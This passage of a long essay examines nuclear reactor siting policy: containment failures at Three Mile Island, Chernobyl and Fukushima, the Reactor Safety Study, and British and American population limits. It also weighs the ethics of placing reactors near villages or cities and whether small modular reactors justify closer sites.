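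Engineers could not settle these questions without a realistic test. The AEC was building a 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho called LOFT (for "loss-of-fluid tests"). It had originally planned to finish the reactor by 1965 and melt its core, but now redirected the project towards emergency cooling, and the schedule slipped repeatedly. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on the research programme, thought much of this effort went into imaginary accidents, because in his view large pipes do not instantly break in two. The ACRS replied in effect that nobody had fully tested the safety systems under the conditions they were meant for.

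Disappointing small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 led to two years of AEC hearings, which Finlayson's *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness* called lengthy, controversial and technically complex. The AEC tightened its rules at the end of 1973. LOFT ran its first test with nuclear fuel in December 1978. The emergency cooling worked, and the core stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted. This was good evidence for the cooling system, but it came long after the AEC had licensed dozens of large plants that relied on it.

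### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC commissioned a large study of accident probabilities, directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC published the final version in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team started with an event such as a broken pipe and drew a tree of what might happen next, with a branch wherever a safety system could work or fail. For each system they worked backwards through the pumps, valves and switches whose failure would disable it. They multiplied the probabilities along each path to estimate how likely that sequence was.

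The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, much higher than the public had been led to expect. But it estimated that most melts would kill few people or none. For a single reactor, it put the chance of an accident causing about 3,300 early deaths at 1 in a billion per year.

The study, which analysed two plants in detail, treated containment failure as a consequence of the melt. At Surry, in Virginia, the team expected most melted cores to go through the floor into the ground, which would hold back much of the radioactivity. They expected about a fifth of melts to break or bypass the containment building above ground. At Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, where the containment was much smaller, they expected nearly all melts to break or bypass it above ground. Assuming that containment would fail independently, 1 time in 100, was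 therefore far too optimistic for either plant.

The Reactor Safety Study also identified a possible accident at Surry that earlier analysts had largely overlooked. Two valves in series separated the high-pressure cooling loop from the low-pressure pipes of the emergency cooling system. If both valves failed, the hot water would burst the weaker pipes outside the containment. The plant would lose its coolant and its emergency cooling, and steam could bypass the containment building. The study estimated the chance of this at about 4 in a million a year.

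Finding such a sequence is much easier than estimating how often hidden shared causes will occur. When Rasmussen's team did not know how strongly two failures were linked, they sometimes took the geometric mean of the probabilities for complete independence and complete dependence. Suppose each of two valves fails 1 time in 1,000. The chance that both fail is 1 in a million if they are independent and 1 in 1,000 if they always fail together. The geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000. This is a sensible compromise if one needs a number, but it is not a measurement, and the true figure may be far from it.

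Critics objected mainly to how confidently the Reactor Safety Study presented its results. The study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, and its summary compared the risk from a hundred reactors to the risk from meteorites. The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and criticised its handling of common-cause failures. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

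A fire in 1975 had shown how an ordinary mistake could cause systems that seemed separate in the design to fail together. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the sealing foam around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. The operators improvised with other pumps to keep the core covered with water.

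### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the second Three Mile Island reactor, ten miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread the instruments, thought the system had too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted.

The containment worked well, but not perfectly. Its isolation valves closed only when the pressure inside rose, so it stayed unsealed for nearly four hours, and contaminated water reached a neighbouring building. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen from the zirconium burned inside the containment and raised the pressure by nearly two atmospheres. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that most such buildings are designed for three to four atmospheres and may hold at more than six. A smaller or weaker building might not have withstood the burn so easily.

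The plant released about 2.5 million curies of noble gases but only about 15 curies of iodine-131, less than a millionth of the amount in the core. The two million people living nearby received an average of about one millirem each. The linear model predicts one cancer death from their total dose of about 2,000 person-rem.

Supporters of containment can fairly treat this accident as their best evidence, because half of a large core melted near a city and people nearby were barely exposed to radiation. But the molten fuel stayed inside the steel vessel, so the accident did not test whether the concrete floor could stop it.

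### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable building. Hackaday's *The Soviet RBMK Reactor* (2021) explains that its designers left out a containment vessel because the reactor was so large that one would have cost too much. The operators could also switch off its safety systems at will. On April 26, 1986, during a test of whether a coasting turbine could power the pumps, the reactor's output surged and it exploded. The explosion threw aside the heavy lid, and the core burned for about ten days.

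About half of the iodine-131 and 30 percent of the caesium-137 in the Chernobyl reactor escaped. The authorities evacuated Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 people two miles away, about a day and a half after the explosion. About 116,000 people left the area that year, and more than 200,000 others moved later. Thirty workers and firefighters died within months. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from several thousand to tens of thousands, depending on the population counted and the assumed effect of small doses.

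Defenders of Western reactors argue that this accident is not evidence against containment because the plant had so little of it, and they are mostly right. The accident does show the danger of lacking containment, and that one group of people can disable several safeguards in the same night. It is uncertain whether a Western containment would have survived that explosion.

### Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is much more damaging to premise 3. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid and a tsunami flooded its emergency power supplies, leaving only one of thirteen diesel generators able to supply power. The cores of three reactors melted over the next few days.

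The containments of all three reactors leaked. The operators needed to vent steam to relieve the pressure, but the vent valves ran on electricity and compressed air, so the flood that had stopped the cooling also obstructed the venting. Workers went into dark, radioactive buildings to open valves by hand. In the first reactor, the containment pressure rose to more than one and a half times the design limit. Hydrogen escaped into the outer buildings and exploded in two of them. It also passed through shared vent pipes into the building of a fourth reactor, which had no fuel in its core, and exploded there.

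| Accident | What the barriers did | What escaped | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Half the core melted; the vessel and containment held | Noble gases and a trace of iodine | About 140,000 people, mostly without orders |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | An explosion opened a reactor that had no full containment | About half the iodine-131 and 30 percent of the caesium-137 | About 116,000 people in 1986 and over 200,000 later |
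| Fukushima, 2011 | Three cores melted and all three containments leaked | About 2 to 8 percent of the iodine-131 and 1 to 3 percent of the caesium-137 | Roughly 150,000 people |

The leaking containments at Fukushima still held back most of the iodine and caesium, and much of what escaped blew out to sea. But the fraction of iodine that escaped was roughly 7 to 27 times the fraction in the AEC's 1962 siting calculation.

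The evacuation killed far more people than the radiation has so far. Dozens of hospital and nursing-home patients died during or soon after the first moves, some after hours on buses without proper care. Fukushima Prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths, mostly of old people, to the disaster's indirect effects, through exhaustion, interrupted treatment and the strain of displacement. The earthquake and tsunami contributed to some of these deaths. The Japanese government has attributed one worker's death, from lung cancer, to radiation.

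Advocates of distance can point out that fewer people would have had to move if fewer had lived near the plant. Others blame the evacuation itself. In 2017, Ian Waddington and colleagues weighed its cost against the life expectancy it saved and concluded that long-term relocation had not been justified. Their argument is easier to make now that the size of the release is known. Officials in March 2011 had to decide while the release might still grow.

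On March 25, 2011, at the request of Prime Minister Naoto Kan, the chair of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, Shunsuke Kondo, sketched a worst case for the Fukushima Daiichi accident. In that scenario, another explosion would drive the workers away, and the remaining reactors and pools of used fuel would then overheat one after another. Compulsory relocation might extend 106 miles from the plant and voluntary relocation 155 miles, far enough to include Tokyo, which is about 140 miles away. Kan later said that 50 million people lived within the larger radius.

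Kondo was planning for a disaster he did not expect, and it did not happen. His sketch still raises problems for relying on either containment or distance. It describes common-cause failure across a whole site, where losing control of one reactor means abandoning its neighbours. But an accident that threatens a city 140 miles away would also reach beyond any distance American regulators have asked for. Distances of ten or twenty miles are useful mainly against smaller releases.

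The Reactor Safety Study estimated 1 melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so one would expect 0.7 accidents at that rate. There were three, and the chance of at least three is about 4 percent. This is a rough comparison, because the study did not cover Soviet reactors or Japanese tsunamis. Two of the three accidents happened at plants with full containments. Even if Fukushima's three leaking buildings are counted as a single failure, containments that failed independently 1 time in 100 would have only a 2 percent chance of at least one failure in two accidents.

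### The siting task force

Even before Three Mile Island, some NRC staff thought that siting relied too much on engineering and too little on distance. A task force that began work in 1978 found, in its August 1979 *Report of the Siting Policy Task Force* (NUREG-0625), that letting designers make up for a poor site with extra equipment had improved the equipment but reduced the attention paid to isolation.

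The task force proposed judging a site without regard to the plant's design. The NRC would fix a minimum exclusion distance and limits on population density instead of calculating doses to set the boundaries. A better filter would no longer justify a smaller zone. The task force also wanted assurance that somebody could limit groundwater contamination if a core melted through the floor. Judging the site separately makes sense if containment can fail with the plant, because the land stays empty whether or not the designers were right.

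Congress told the NRC in 1980 to write rules along these lines. The NRC asked for comments on seven of the task force's nine recommendations in *Modification of the Policy and Regulatory Practice*. Utilities objected that a well-tested design feature ought to count in a site's favour. A fixed distance would apply equally to plants with excellent and mediocre containments, which gives builders less reason to improve them.

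The NRC also doubted that distance was worth the cost. Its *Task II.A* takes accident risks from WASH-1400 and assumes an average density of 340 people per square mile. On those figures, moving a reactor from an average site to a completely deserted one would save at most 150 person-rem a year, or 6,000 over forty years. The power lost along a hundred-mile line and the extra shutdowns would cost more than $100 million, or about $17,000 per person-rem. At five fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, that is about $33 million for each death avoided. The longer line would also make accidents slightly more likely, because faults on it would disturb the plant more often.

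This is a serious argument against extreme isolation. But its risk estimates come from the same study whose overall risk figure the NRC had stopped treating as reliable. If the true risk were ten times higher, the cost per avoided death would fall to $3.3 million. The task force wanted fixed distances largely because nobody could be confident in such estimates, so an argument that depends on them cannot fully answer the task force's reasoning.

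In 1984 the NRC's commissioners decided to settle their safety goals and source term estimates before writing new siting rules. Nobody was proposing new plants at the time, and the staff closed the issue without new requirements. In the early 1990s the NRC tried again, proposing to set exclusion areas and population limits directly and to stop using dose calculations to judge sites. The final version, NRC's *Reactor Site Criteria Including Seismic and Earthquake Engineering Criteria* (1996), kept the dose calculations and left the density figures in guidance. eCFR's *§ 100.21 Non-seismic siting criteria* also keeps the old link between the low population zone and the nearest town, so a plant's calculated performance still helps decide how far from a town it must be.

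### Containments built for a melted core

Designers of newer reactors reply that they no longer assume the core will stay solid. They have done roughly what the ACRS asked for in 1966.

In the European EPR, molten fuel that leaves the vessel spreads over a floor of about 170 square metres. Spreading gives it much more surface for its volume, and water cools it from below and above. In Westinghouse's AP1000, operators flood the space around the vessel so that the fuel stays inside it. Water from a tank on the roof then runs down the outside of the steel containment for three days without pumps, so a flood that cut off the electricity and stopped the pumps would not also stop this cooling. Both designs include devices that burn off or recombine hydrogen before it can build up.

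Some owners have improved older plants too. The Swedish reactors at Barsebäck stood about twelve miles from Copenhagen. In 1985 their owner added a large concrete tower full of gravel, which would trap most of the radioactive particles if operators had to vent the containment. After Fukushima, several other countries required filtered vents.

Experiments support part of the reply. In 2000 and 2001, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories pressurized a quarter-scale concrete containment until it broke. It began to leak badly at about 2.5 times its design pressure and ruptured at about 3.6 times. In the 1990s, researchers at Ispra in Italy poured up to 180 kilograms of molten uranium and zirconium oxides into water and saw no explosion strong enough to suggest that a containment would fail. Belles and colleagues add that the models behind the NRC's severe-accident release estimates of about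 1981 had known deficiencies, which tended to make the estimates too large.

These gains make Fukushima's 1960s containments a poor guide to a new plant. But a large core weighs more than a hundred tons, the Sandia model was tested cold and without ageing seals around its cables, and nobody has tested a full-sized modern reactor by melting its core.

The NRC expects a new design's containment to fail in no more than about one melt in ten, a more modest target than the argument for city sites might suggest. The very low release figures for new reactors therefore depend heavily on their designers' estimates of how often the core will melt, and those estimates can miss shared causes of failure just as Rasmussen's could. A core catcher can't help when the release bypasses the containment building, for example through broken steam generator tubes and an open valve to the outside air.

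## The number of people nearby, and whether it matters

Suppose the first three premises hold, and a reactor exposes each neighbour to a one-in-a-million risk of death each year. The expected toll is one death a century at a site with 10,000 neighbours and one a year at a city site with a million. A regulator who considers only individual risk has no reason to prefer either site, while one who considers total deaths would want the city reactor to be a hundred times safer.

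The NRC has standards for both individual and societal risk. Its 1986 health goals concern individuals. For people within ten miles of a plant, the average risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be at most a thousandth of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes, or about two in a million a year. A plant with five million people within that distance could meet the goal while causing ten expected deaths a year. The NRC's guidance on population density partly addresses this total. In 2020, NRC staff explained that restricting sites by population density was largely meant to limit societal risk from severe accidents.

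### One disaster or many separate deaths

The expected number of deaths does not show whether people die one at a time or many at once. Suppose one plant kills one person every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people at once. Both average one death a year, but many people would think the second plant is worse, and some governments set stricter limits for large accidents.

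Some people treat a death in a large accident as worse than a death in a small one, partly because a large accident does damage beyond the deaths. It can kill a district's doctors and officials along with its other residents, and leave a town empty for years. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors within fourteen months and burned more imported fuel. But an analyst could count these losses directly, without giving each death more weight.

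A better reason for strictness is that nobody can check the estimate for a rare disaster. If the first plant kills ten people a year instead of one, the error will soon be clear from the records. But the second plant would still have an 82 percent chance of running for twenty years without a disaster even if its yearly chance of one were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. A stricter limit on large accidents allows for such errors, and this reason holds even if many deaths in one accident are no worse than the same number in separate accidents.

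The main objection to giving large accidents extra weight is that it can increase the total number of deaths. If the same money could prevent either one expected death from disasters or two from ordinary accidents, a regulator who chooses the first lets more people die.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that aversion to large accidents also conflicts with fairness. Suppose a planner must choose between an option that will certainly kill one of two people and spare the other, and an option that gives each an independent 50 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Sharing the risk seems fairer, but it brings a one in four chance that both die, so a planner who cared only about avoiding double deaths would have to choose the certain death of one person.

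### Farmer's curve

At a conference in Vienna in 1967, F. R. Farmer, the British critic of the maximum credible accident, proposed a limit on the whole range of accidents. His graph had the size of an iodine-131 release along the bottom and its yearly frequency up the side. A downward-sloping line separated acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones. Analysts would plot each accident they could identify, and designers would have to make any accident above the line rarer or smaller.

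Both scales on the graph were logarithmic, and the main part of the line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. A slope of −1 would have required it to be only ten times as rare, which would keep the expected harm the same if harm is proportional to the size of the release. Farmer's steeper line was therefore stricter about large releases than their expected harm alone required.

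The line limited releases and not deaths, so it did not depend on who lived nearby. To find out what the site contributed, Farmer compared three kinds of place. Grimston and Nuttall (2013), in *The Siting of UK Nuclear Power Installations*, give the definitions that analysts later settled on:

| Site | People nearby |
|---|---|
| Remote | Villages totalling about 10,000 people at 4 to 5 miles, and 150 people per square mile in the countryside |
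| Semi-urban | A city of 200,000 at 3 to 5 miles, a conurbation of a million at 20 to 30 miles, and 300 people per square mile in the countryside |
| City (hypothetical) | 12,800 people per square mile from half a mile out to 10 miles |

Farmer estimated that moving a reactor from a remote site to a semi-urban one would multiply the total risk to the public by about ten, and that moving it into a city would multiply it by ten again. Most of this hundredfold increase comes from population density, which is 85 times higher at the city site than in the countryside around the remote site.

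Farmer thought a factor of 100 from a remote site was a fairly small advantage, and warned that "it is no use gaining a factor of 3 or 5 in safety" through siting if inattention to engineering loses a factor of 10 or 100. This is true, but it is a reason not to neglect engineering, and a utility can build a good reactor on a remote site. A factor of 100 is also as much as a containment building contributes if it fails independently 1 time in 100, and a common-cause failure in the plant cannot remove the advantage of a remote site.

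Farmer wanted reactors safe enough to build anywhere, but his argument for them did not depend on premise 4. He counted the extra people at a city site and believed that engineers could compensate for the added risk. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution later cited his small factor when it supported sites nearer to towns. Its agreement adds little independent support, because Farmer was its technical consultant.

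### Counting the dead

An F-N curve directly reflects how many people live near a site. It shows, for each number N, the yearly chance F of an accident that kills at least N people. The same reactor has a different curve at every site, because the same release kills more people where more people live.

Dutch officials developed a well-known limit of this kind for hazardous industry in the 1980s:

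F < 0.001 / N²

The Dutch limit for accidents that kill at least ten people is 1 in 100,000 a year. The table compares the Dutch limits with a rule that starts from the same point but lowers the limit only tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths.

| People killed | Dutch limit (per year) | Limit in proportion to deaths (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
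| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a plant has a 1 in a million chance each year of an accident that kills one neighbour in a thousand. Each neighbour's yearly risk is one in a billion, far below the Dutch limit on individual risk of one in a million. With 10,000 neighbours, the accident kills ten people and is ten times rarer than the societal limit requires. With a million neighbours, it kills 1,000 people and is a thousand times more frequent than that limit allows. Under Premise 4, the two sites are equally acceptable.

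Where to set the limit is a political choice. In 2001 the British Health and Safety Executive suggested that an accident killing at least 50 people would be intolerable if its chance was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch formula gives 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter. This overstates the difference, because British operators must also reduce smaller risks where they reasonably can. Dutch authorities came to treat their limit as a guideline that a local council could exceed if it explained why.

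F-N curves of this kind usually count only people killed directly by the accident, which suits explosions and poison gas better than reactors. By that count, the radiation released at Fukushima killed nobody, although roughly 150,000 people had to leave their homes. A reactor site could therefore pass a test based on these curves even if an accident there could force a whole city to evacuate.

### The British formula

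British planners had been limiting the number of people living near reactors since 1955, when two government scientists, W. G. Marley and T. M. Fry, proposed the first criteria. To limit disruption as well as injury, they proposed that an accident should not force more than 10,000 people to leave temporarily or restrict their lives, except in unusual weather. In any 10-degree wedge around a reactor, they allowed fewer than 500 people within 1.5 miles, 10,000 within 5 miles and 100,000 within 10 miles. The limits for the whole circle were six times as high.

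British officials called sites that met these criteria "remote", but the criteria allowed 600,000 people within ten miles, nearly four times what American guidance allows today. Britain is a crowded island. Wartime American criteria had called for 50 miles between a plutonium reactor and a town of 50,000, which would have ruled out nearly all of Britain except parts of northern and western Scotland.

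In February 1968 Richard Marsh, the Minister of Power, told Parliament that gas-cooled reactors in prestressed concrete vessels could stand "much nearer built-up areas than we have so far permitted". Many separate steel cables hold such a vessel in compression, so engineers expected it to crack and leak before it burst. The government relied heavily on the vessel because the reactors had no separate American-style containment building. In March a member asked Marsh how dense a nearby population he would allow. He could not give precise figures, but he was not yet contemplating reactors within a mile or two of full urban development.

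His decision opened the way for Hartlepool, five miles from Middlesbrough, and Heysham, on the Lancashire coast. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which was to build Hartlepool, told county planners that there was "no possibility of harmful effects" on local people, a much stronger claim than Marsh had made.

At first the only limit was that officials had to be able to evacuate any 30-degree sector within a few kilometres of the plant in two hours. Inspectors then wanted a numerical test to help companies choose sites and help the government control later house building. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Land Use Planning and the Siting of Nuclear Installations* (2018), they set the limits at about a tenth of the risk calculated for a fully urban site, and high enough to accommodate Heysham and its expected growth. Officials drew the limits to include a site they had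 already approved, which is also the weakness of the AEC's use of Indian Point as a benchmark.

The present test, known as the semi-urban criterion, works like this:

1. Analysts divide the land around the reactor into bands one kilometre wide, out to 30 kilometres, and into sectors of 30 degrees.
2. They multiply the population of each band by a weight proportional to 1/R^1.5, where R is the band's average distance from the reactor. One person at 2 kilometres therefore counts as much as about 32 people at 20.
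3. They add up the weighted population from the reactor out to 2 kilometres, then out to 3, and so on to 30.
4. They divide each total by the total for an imaginary site with nobody within the first kilometre and an even population beyond it. The imaginary density is 5,000 people per square kilometre for a sector and 1,000 for the whole circle.

Every ratio must be below 1. The weights are based on how radioactive iodine disperses, and they fall with distance at the same rate as the thyroid dose in the AEC's 1962 calculation.

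Suppose a village of 5,341 people lies between one and two kilometres from the reactor, all in one sector. That part of the sector covers π × (2² − 1²) / 12, or 0.785 square kilometres, so the limit is 3,927 people. The ratio of population to limit is 1.36, and the site fails. If the edge of a sector ran through the middle of the village, each half would have a ratio of about 0.68 and the site would pass. Analysts therefore turn the sectors in steps of 5 degrees and repeat the calculation. This gives 72 positions at each of 29 distances, plus 29 results for the whole circle, or 2,117 ratios.

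The sector limit restricts how many people a single plume could reach. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, it is surprisingly generous, since that is about the density of Farmer's hypothetical city. The limit for the whole circle has a different purpose, because the wind carries a short release over only part of it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation bases that limit on societal risk.

In its own worked example, three cities of about a million people each stand on a plain, and planners consider sites about 20 kilometres from the centres of one, two or all three. The first site passes comfortably, with a highest ratio of 0.66. The second scores 0.89, so officials might have to restrict house building for decades to keep it below 1. The third site passes in every sector but fails for the whole circle. Adding the third city need not raise the risk to any individual in the first two, yet it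 makes the site unacceptable.

### The American figure

The American guidance is simpler and sets a limit of 500 people per square mile, which allows about 1,600 people within one mile of a reactor and 157,000 within ten. Analysts check this limit at every radius out to 20 miles instead of weighting people by distance. The effect is similar, since a town of 30,000 can be within the limit at ten miles but exceed it at three.

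The American figure of 500 people per square mile is 193 per square kilometre, so the British limit for the whole circle is about five times as high. Within 30 kilometres, the British criterion would allow an evenly spread population of about 2.8 million, and the American guidance about 550,000. Even the countryside in the British example, at 400 people per square kilometre, would be twice as dense as the American guidance allows. The American limit is lower because the United States has more empty land, which makes a low limit easier to meet, and not because its reactors are more dangerous.

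F. de Vathaire, a panellist at the 1967 Vienna conference, thought that sparsely populated countries tended to focus on distance and the largest dose to any one person, while crowded countries preferred to estimate total harm, partly because that could justify sites near cities. A country that counts the harm to everyone can still build near many people if it believes its estimate of the accident rate.

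Neither limit is based on a calculation of how many deaths are acceptable. NRC staff have suggested measuring societal risk by multiplying the area around a plant by that area's population density and a factor for the size of the release. This measure is useful for comparing sites, but it leaves out how often such a release would happen. Both countries have been reconsidering their limits for newer reactors, though *Too Close To Home* (Stephenson Harwood, 2026) reports that the British government kept its criterion in the policy statement that took effect in December 2025.

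### Ninety-one sites

In the Sandia siting study, *Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development*, Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues (1982) came close to directly testing how much the nearby population contributes to an accident's consequences. They modelled an identical 1,120-megawatt reactor with the same set of releases at each of 91 American sites, and calculated the consequences using each site's own population and weather, so differences in the results came from the sites.

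The number of casualties depended heavily on how many people lived around a site and where they lived, on the size of the release, and on the weather at the time. The researchers concluded that low population density was desirable for limiting societal risk, but that planners had to balance it against the availability of sites.

In November 1982 a congressional subcommittee released worst-case figures from the same project, and newspapers printed them. The highest figure for early deaths, about 100,000, was for Salem in New Jersey, the plant that its owner had moved from crowded Burlington to a thinly populated township. The figure for Indian Point was about 50,000.

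Rain probably explains Salem's worst-case figure. A shower can wash much of a radioactive cloud out of the air in one place, and Wilmington, Delaware, is about 18 miles away. The worst case combines the largest release, a wind towards the city, and rain as the cloud passes over it. On most days, the empty land around Salem would protect people better than Burlington's suburbs could. The worst-case figure is therefore poor evidence for ranking the two sites, but it does show that moving a plant away from one town can still leave another city within reach of a release.

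Critics accused the NRC of misleading the public about the worst case, and NRC officials briefed the commissioners on the study and the complaint. Robert Bernero, who directed the NRC's risk analysis, had written in the study's foreword that its results "do not represent nuclear power risk", because the calculations assumed that the release had already happened. NRC staff put the chance of the largest release at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, with very large uncertainties. Bernero was right that consequences without probabilities can mislead, but the consequences for different sites can still be compared if the probability is wrong by the same factor at every site.

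### Whether a village should take the risk

Harland Forbes of Con Ed had argued that a plant was either safe to build or not, however many people it affected. Engineers in other fields don't treat safety this way. Under American aviation guidance, a failure capable of destroying an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For the smallest private aircraft, the figure is once in a million. The standard is looser partly because fewer people are on board, and also because private pilots accept their own risk and would find it expensive to meet a stricter one.

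Forbes's argument is more persuasive as a villager's complaint. If officials think a reactor is too dangerous for a city, a villager can ask why her life deserves less protection, since having few neighbours does not reduce her own risk.

The philosopher John Taurek defended a version of this view in 1977. He imagined a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who need a fifth each, and said he would toss a coin to decide. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths, so the five people's losses cannot be added together to outweigh the one person's. Applied to reactors, his argument suggests that a small risk to each of a million city residents does not outweigh the same risk to one villager.

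Most philosophers reject his conclusion. T. M. Scanlon and others have developed a reply that doesn't add lives together. The villager's claim to protection balances the claim of one city resident, but thousands of other city residents have claims that nothing balances. If officials ignore those claims, these residents have no effect on the decision, although each has as much at stake as the villager. This is a good reason to choose the village as the site when everything else is equal, and it doesn't assume that anyone in the city matters more than the villager.

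Possible sites often differ in more than the number of people nearby. Fukushima Daiichi belonged to Tokyo's electricity company and supplied the Tokyo region, while a different company supplied the people around the plant. Those living nearby accepted the danger of a plant that mainly benefited people 140 miles away. A reactor in Tokyo would have placed more of the risk on the people who benefited, but it would have exposed many more people to the same accident.

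Building a plant near a village rather than a city is easier to defend if the plant has to meet the same engineering standard in either place, so that nobody in the village has weaker containment because of where they live. At Hope Creek, the remote site may have received a worse plant.

### Consent and compensation

A community can agree to take the risk in return for money. Under laws passed in 1974, Japan taxed electricity and gave some of the proceeds to towns that hosted power plants. Futaba, one of the two towns beside Fukushima Daiichi, depended so heavily on this income that in 1991 its council asked for two more reactors. The council did consent in one sense, but a town that needs the next payment to maintain its budget is not very free to refuse.

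The vote also left out many people the accident later affected. The village of Iitate, about 25 miles northwest of the plant, did not host it and gained little from it. The wind carried heavy contamination there in March 2011, and the government ordered everyone to leave. Asking every community that a release might reach would probably give somebody a veto, especially near a city.

Offering people money can make them less willing to consent. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in a Swiss community that the government was considering for a nuclear waste store. About 51 percent said they would accept it. When the researchers offered yearly compensation, support fell to about 25 percent. They concluded that the offer had weakened people's sense of civic duty. The survey covered only a waste store in one small community, so it may not predict how people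 would respond to a reactor.

Fair compensation would also make the number of neighbours matter to the builder. If a utility values each expected death at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death costs it $10 a year per neighbour. That comes to $100,000 a year at a site with 10,000 neighbours and $10 million at one with a million. A large plant could afford either, and the city site might save more than $10 million a year on power lines. If the true risk is a hundred times higher, the fair payments rise to $10 million and $1 billion a year, and the plant could not afford the city site.

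Compensation after an accident creates a problem for premise 4. In 1957 Congress limited the total compensation for a nuclear accident to $560 million, less than a tenth of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. The full sum would have given 1,000 households $560,000 each, or a million households $560 each. Congress has since raised the limit to more than $10 billion and could vote for more after an accident, but a fixed sum still has to be shared among more people in a city, as do hospital beds and roads out of town. A person's chance of escaping, getting treatment and replacing a lost home therefore depends partly on how many other people need to do the same.

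## Whether smaller and newer reactors may be built closer to people

The sites that the AEC discouraged in the 1960s were for large, water-cooled reactors. Many developers now want to build much smaller ones, and some want to cool them with gas, liquid metal or molten salt. A small modular reactor usually generates up to about 300 megawatts of electricity and arrives from a factory in large sections. A microreactor generates a few megawatts and may fit on a lorry. The designers of these newer reactors argue that the old distances guard against accidents that their reactors could not have.

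### The renewed argument

The argument for building small reactors closer to people is that they hold less radioactive material, their accidents develop slowly, and they can cool themselves without electricity or operators. An accident would therefore release less material, and release it later. In May 2020, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff accepted in SECY-20-0045, a policy paper for the agency's commissioners, that such features might justify sites closer to towns "if demonstrated".

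As with hazardous chemicals, the most dependable of these protections is holding less radioactive material, but reactors described as small vary widely in size. The American company Radiant is developing Kaleidos, which would generate one megawatt of electricity. Finland's Steady Energy has a 50-megawatt design that produces only heat. NuScale, another American company, has offered plants with up to twelve modules, each producing 250 megawatts of heat. Rolls-Royce's small reactor would generate 470 megawatts of electricity from about 1,360 megawatts of heat.

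The last column of the table compares these designs with Fukushima, where three reactors with a combined heat output of about 6,100 megawatts lost at least 1 percent of their caesium-137. The comparison assumes that the amount of caesium in a core is proportional to the core's heat output.

| Reactor | Heat output | Radius under the old square-root rule | Share of its caesium that would match the lowest Fukushima estimate |
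|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleidos | About 3 MW | 0.5 miles | More than it holds |
| Steady Energy | 50 MW | 2.2 miles | More than it holds |
| One NuScale module | 250 MW | 5.0 miles | About 25 percent |
| Rolls-Royce | About 1,360 MW | 11.7 miles | About 4.5 percent |
| Large modern reactor | 3,000 MW | 17.3 miles | About 2 percent |

A microreactor could not release as much caesium as Fukushima did in any accident. A Steady Energy reactor would come fairly close if it released all its caesium, though it is hard to see how a cool, low-pressure reactor could do so. The Rolls-Royce reactor is nearly as powerful as the one Boston Edison wanted to build at Weymouth, so its size hardly sets it apart from plants the AEC kept away from cities.

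Whether an accident would unfold more slowly depends on the design. Some gas-cooled reactors use fuel particles about a millimetre across, each a uranium kernel inside layers of carbon and silicon carbide. These layers hold in most fission products up to about 1,600 degrees Celsius. The core also contains many tons of graphite, which absorbs heat, so in an accident the core would heat up over hours or days, giving people nearby more time to leave.

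Small reactors are also easier to cool without pumps. By the usual formula for heat after shutdown, a 50-megawatt reactor would boil away about 77 tons of water in a week, which would fit in a tank 14 feet on each side, while a 3,000-megawatt reactor would boil away about 4,600 tons. A designer can therefore put a small reactor in a pool large enough to keep it cool until help arrives.

These features mainly strengthen premise 2, that containment keeps the release below the limit. They also help with premise 3, because a flood that cuts off the electricity, as happened at Fukushima, would no longer stop the cooling. But several of the new designs have no heavy containment building and rely mostly on the fuel coating. A manufacturing fault could weaken the coating on millions of particles at once, and there would be much less outside the coating to stop a leak.

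Smaller and newer reactors do little to support premise 1, that engineers have identified the worst accident worth planning for. The premise may even be weaker for an unfamiliar coolant or fuel, because analysts have less experience of how it fails. These reactors do not affect premise 4, because any given release still harms more people in a city.

### A population test based on dose

The 2020 staff paper gave the commissioners four options:

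1. Keep the guidance of 500 people per square mile out to 20 miles, and consider exceptions case by case.
2. Vary the permitted population with the reactor's power.
3. Set the area in which density matters by calculating the doses from accidents in each design.
4. Estimate the whole loss to society, including lost land, displaced people and decontamination, probably in dollars.

Scaling by power is attractive because a reactor's power leaves little room for argument. In a simple version, where the permitted density rises in proportion as power falls, a 250-megawatt module could have 6,000 people per square mile around it. A plant with twelve modules would be back at 500. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, called scaling by power too simplistic and preferred the broad estimate of social loss if the NRC was going to change anything.

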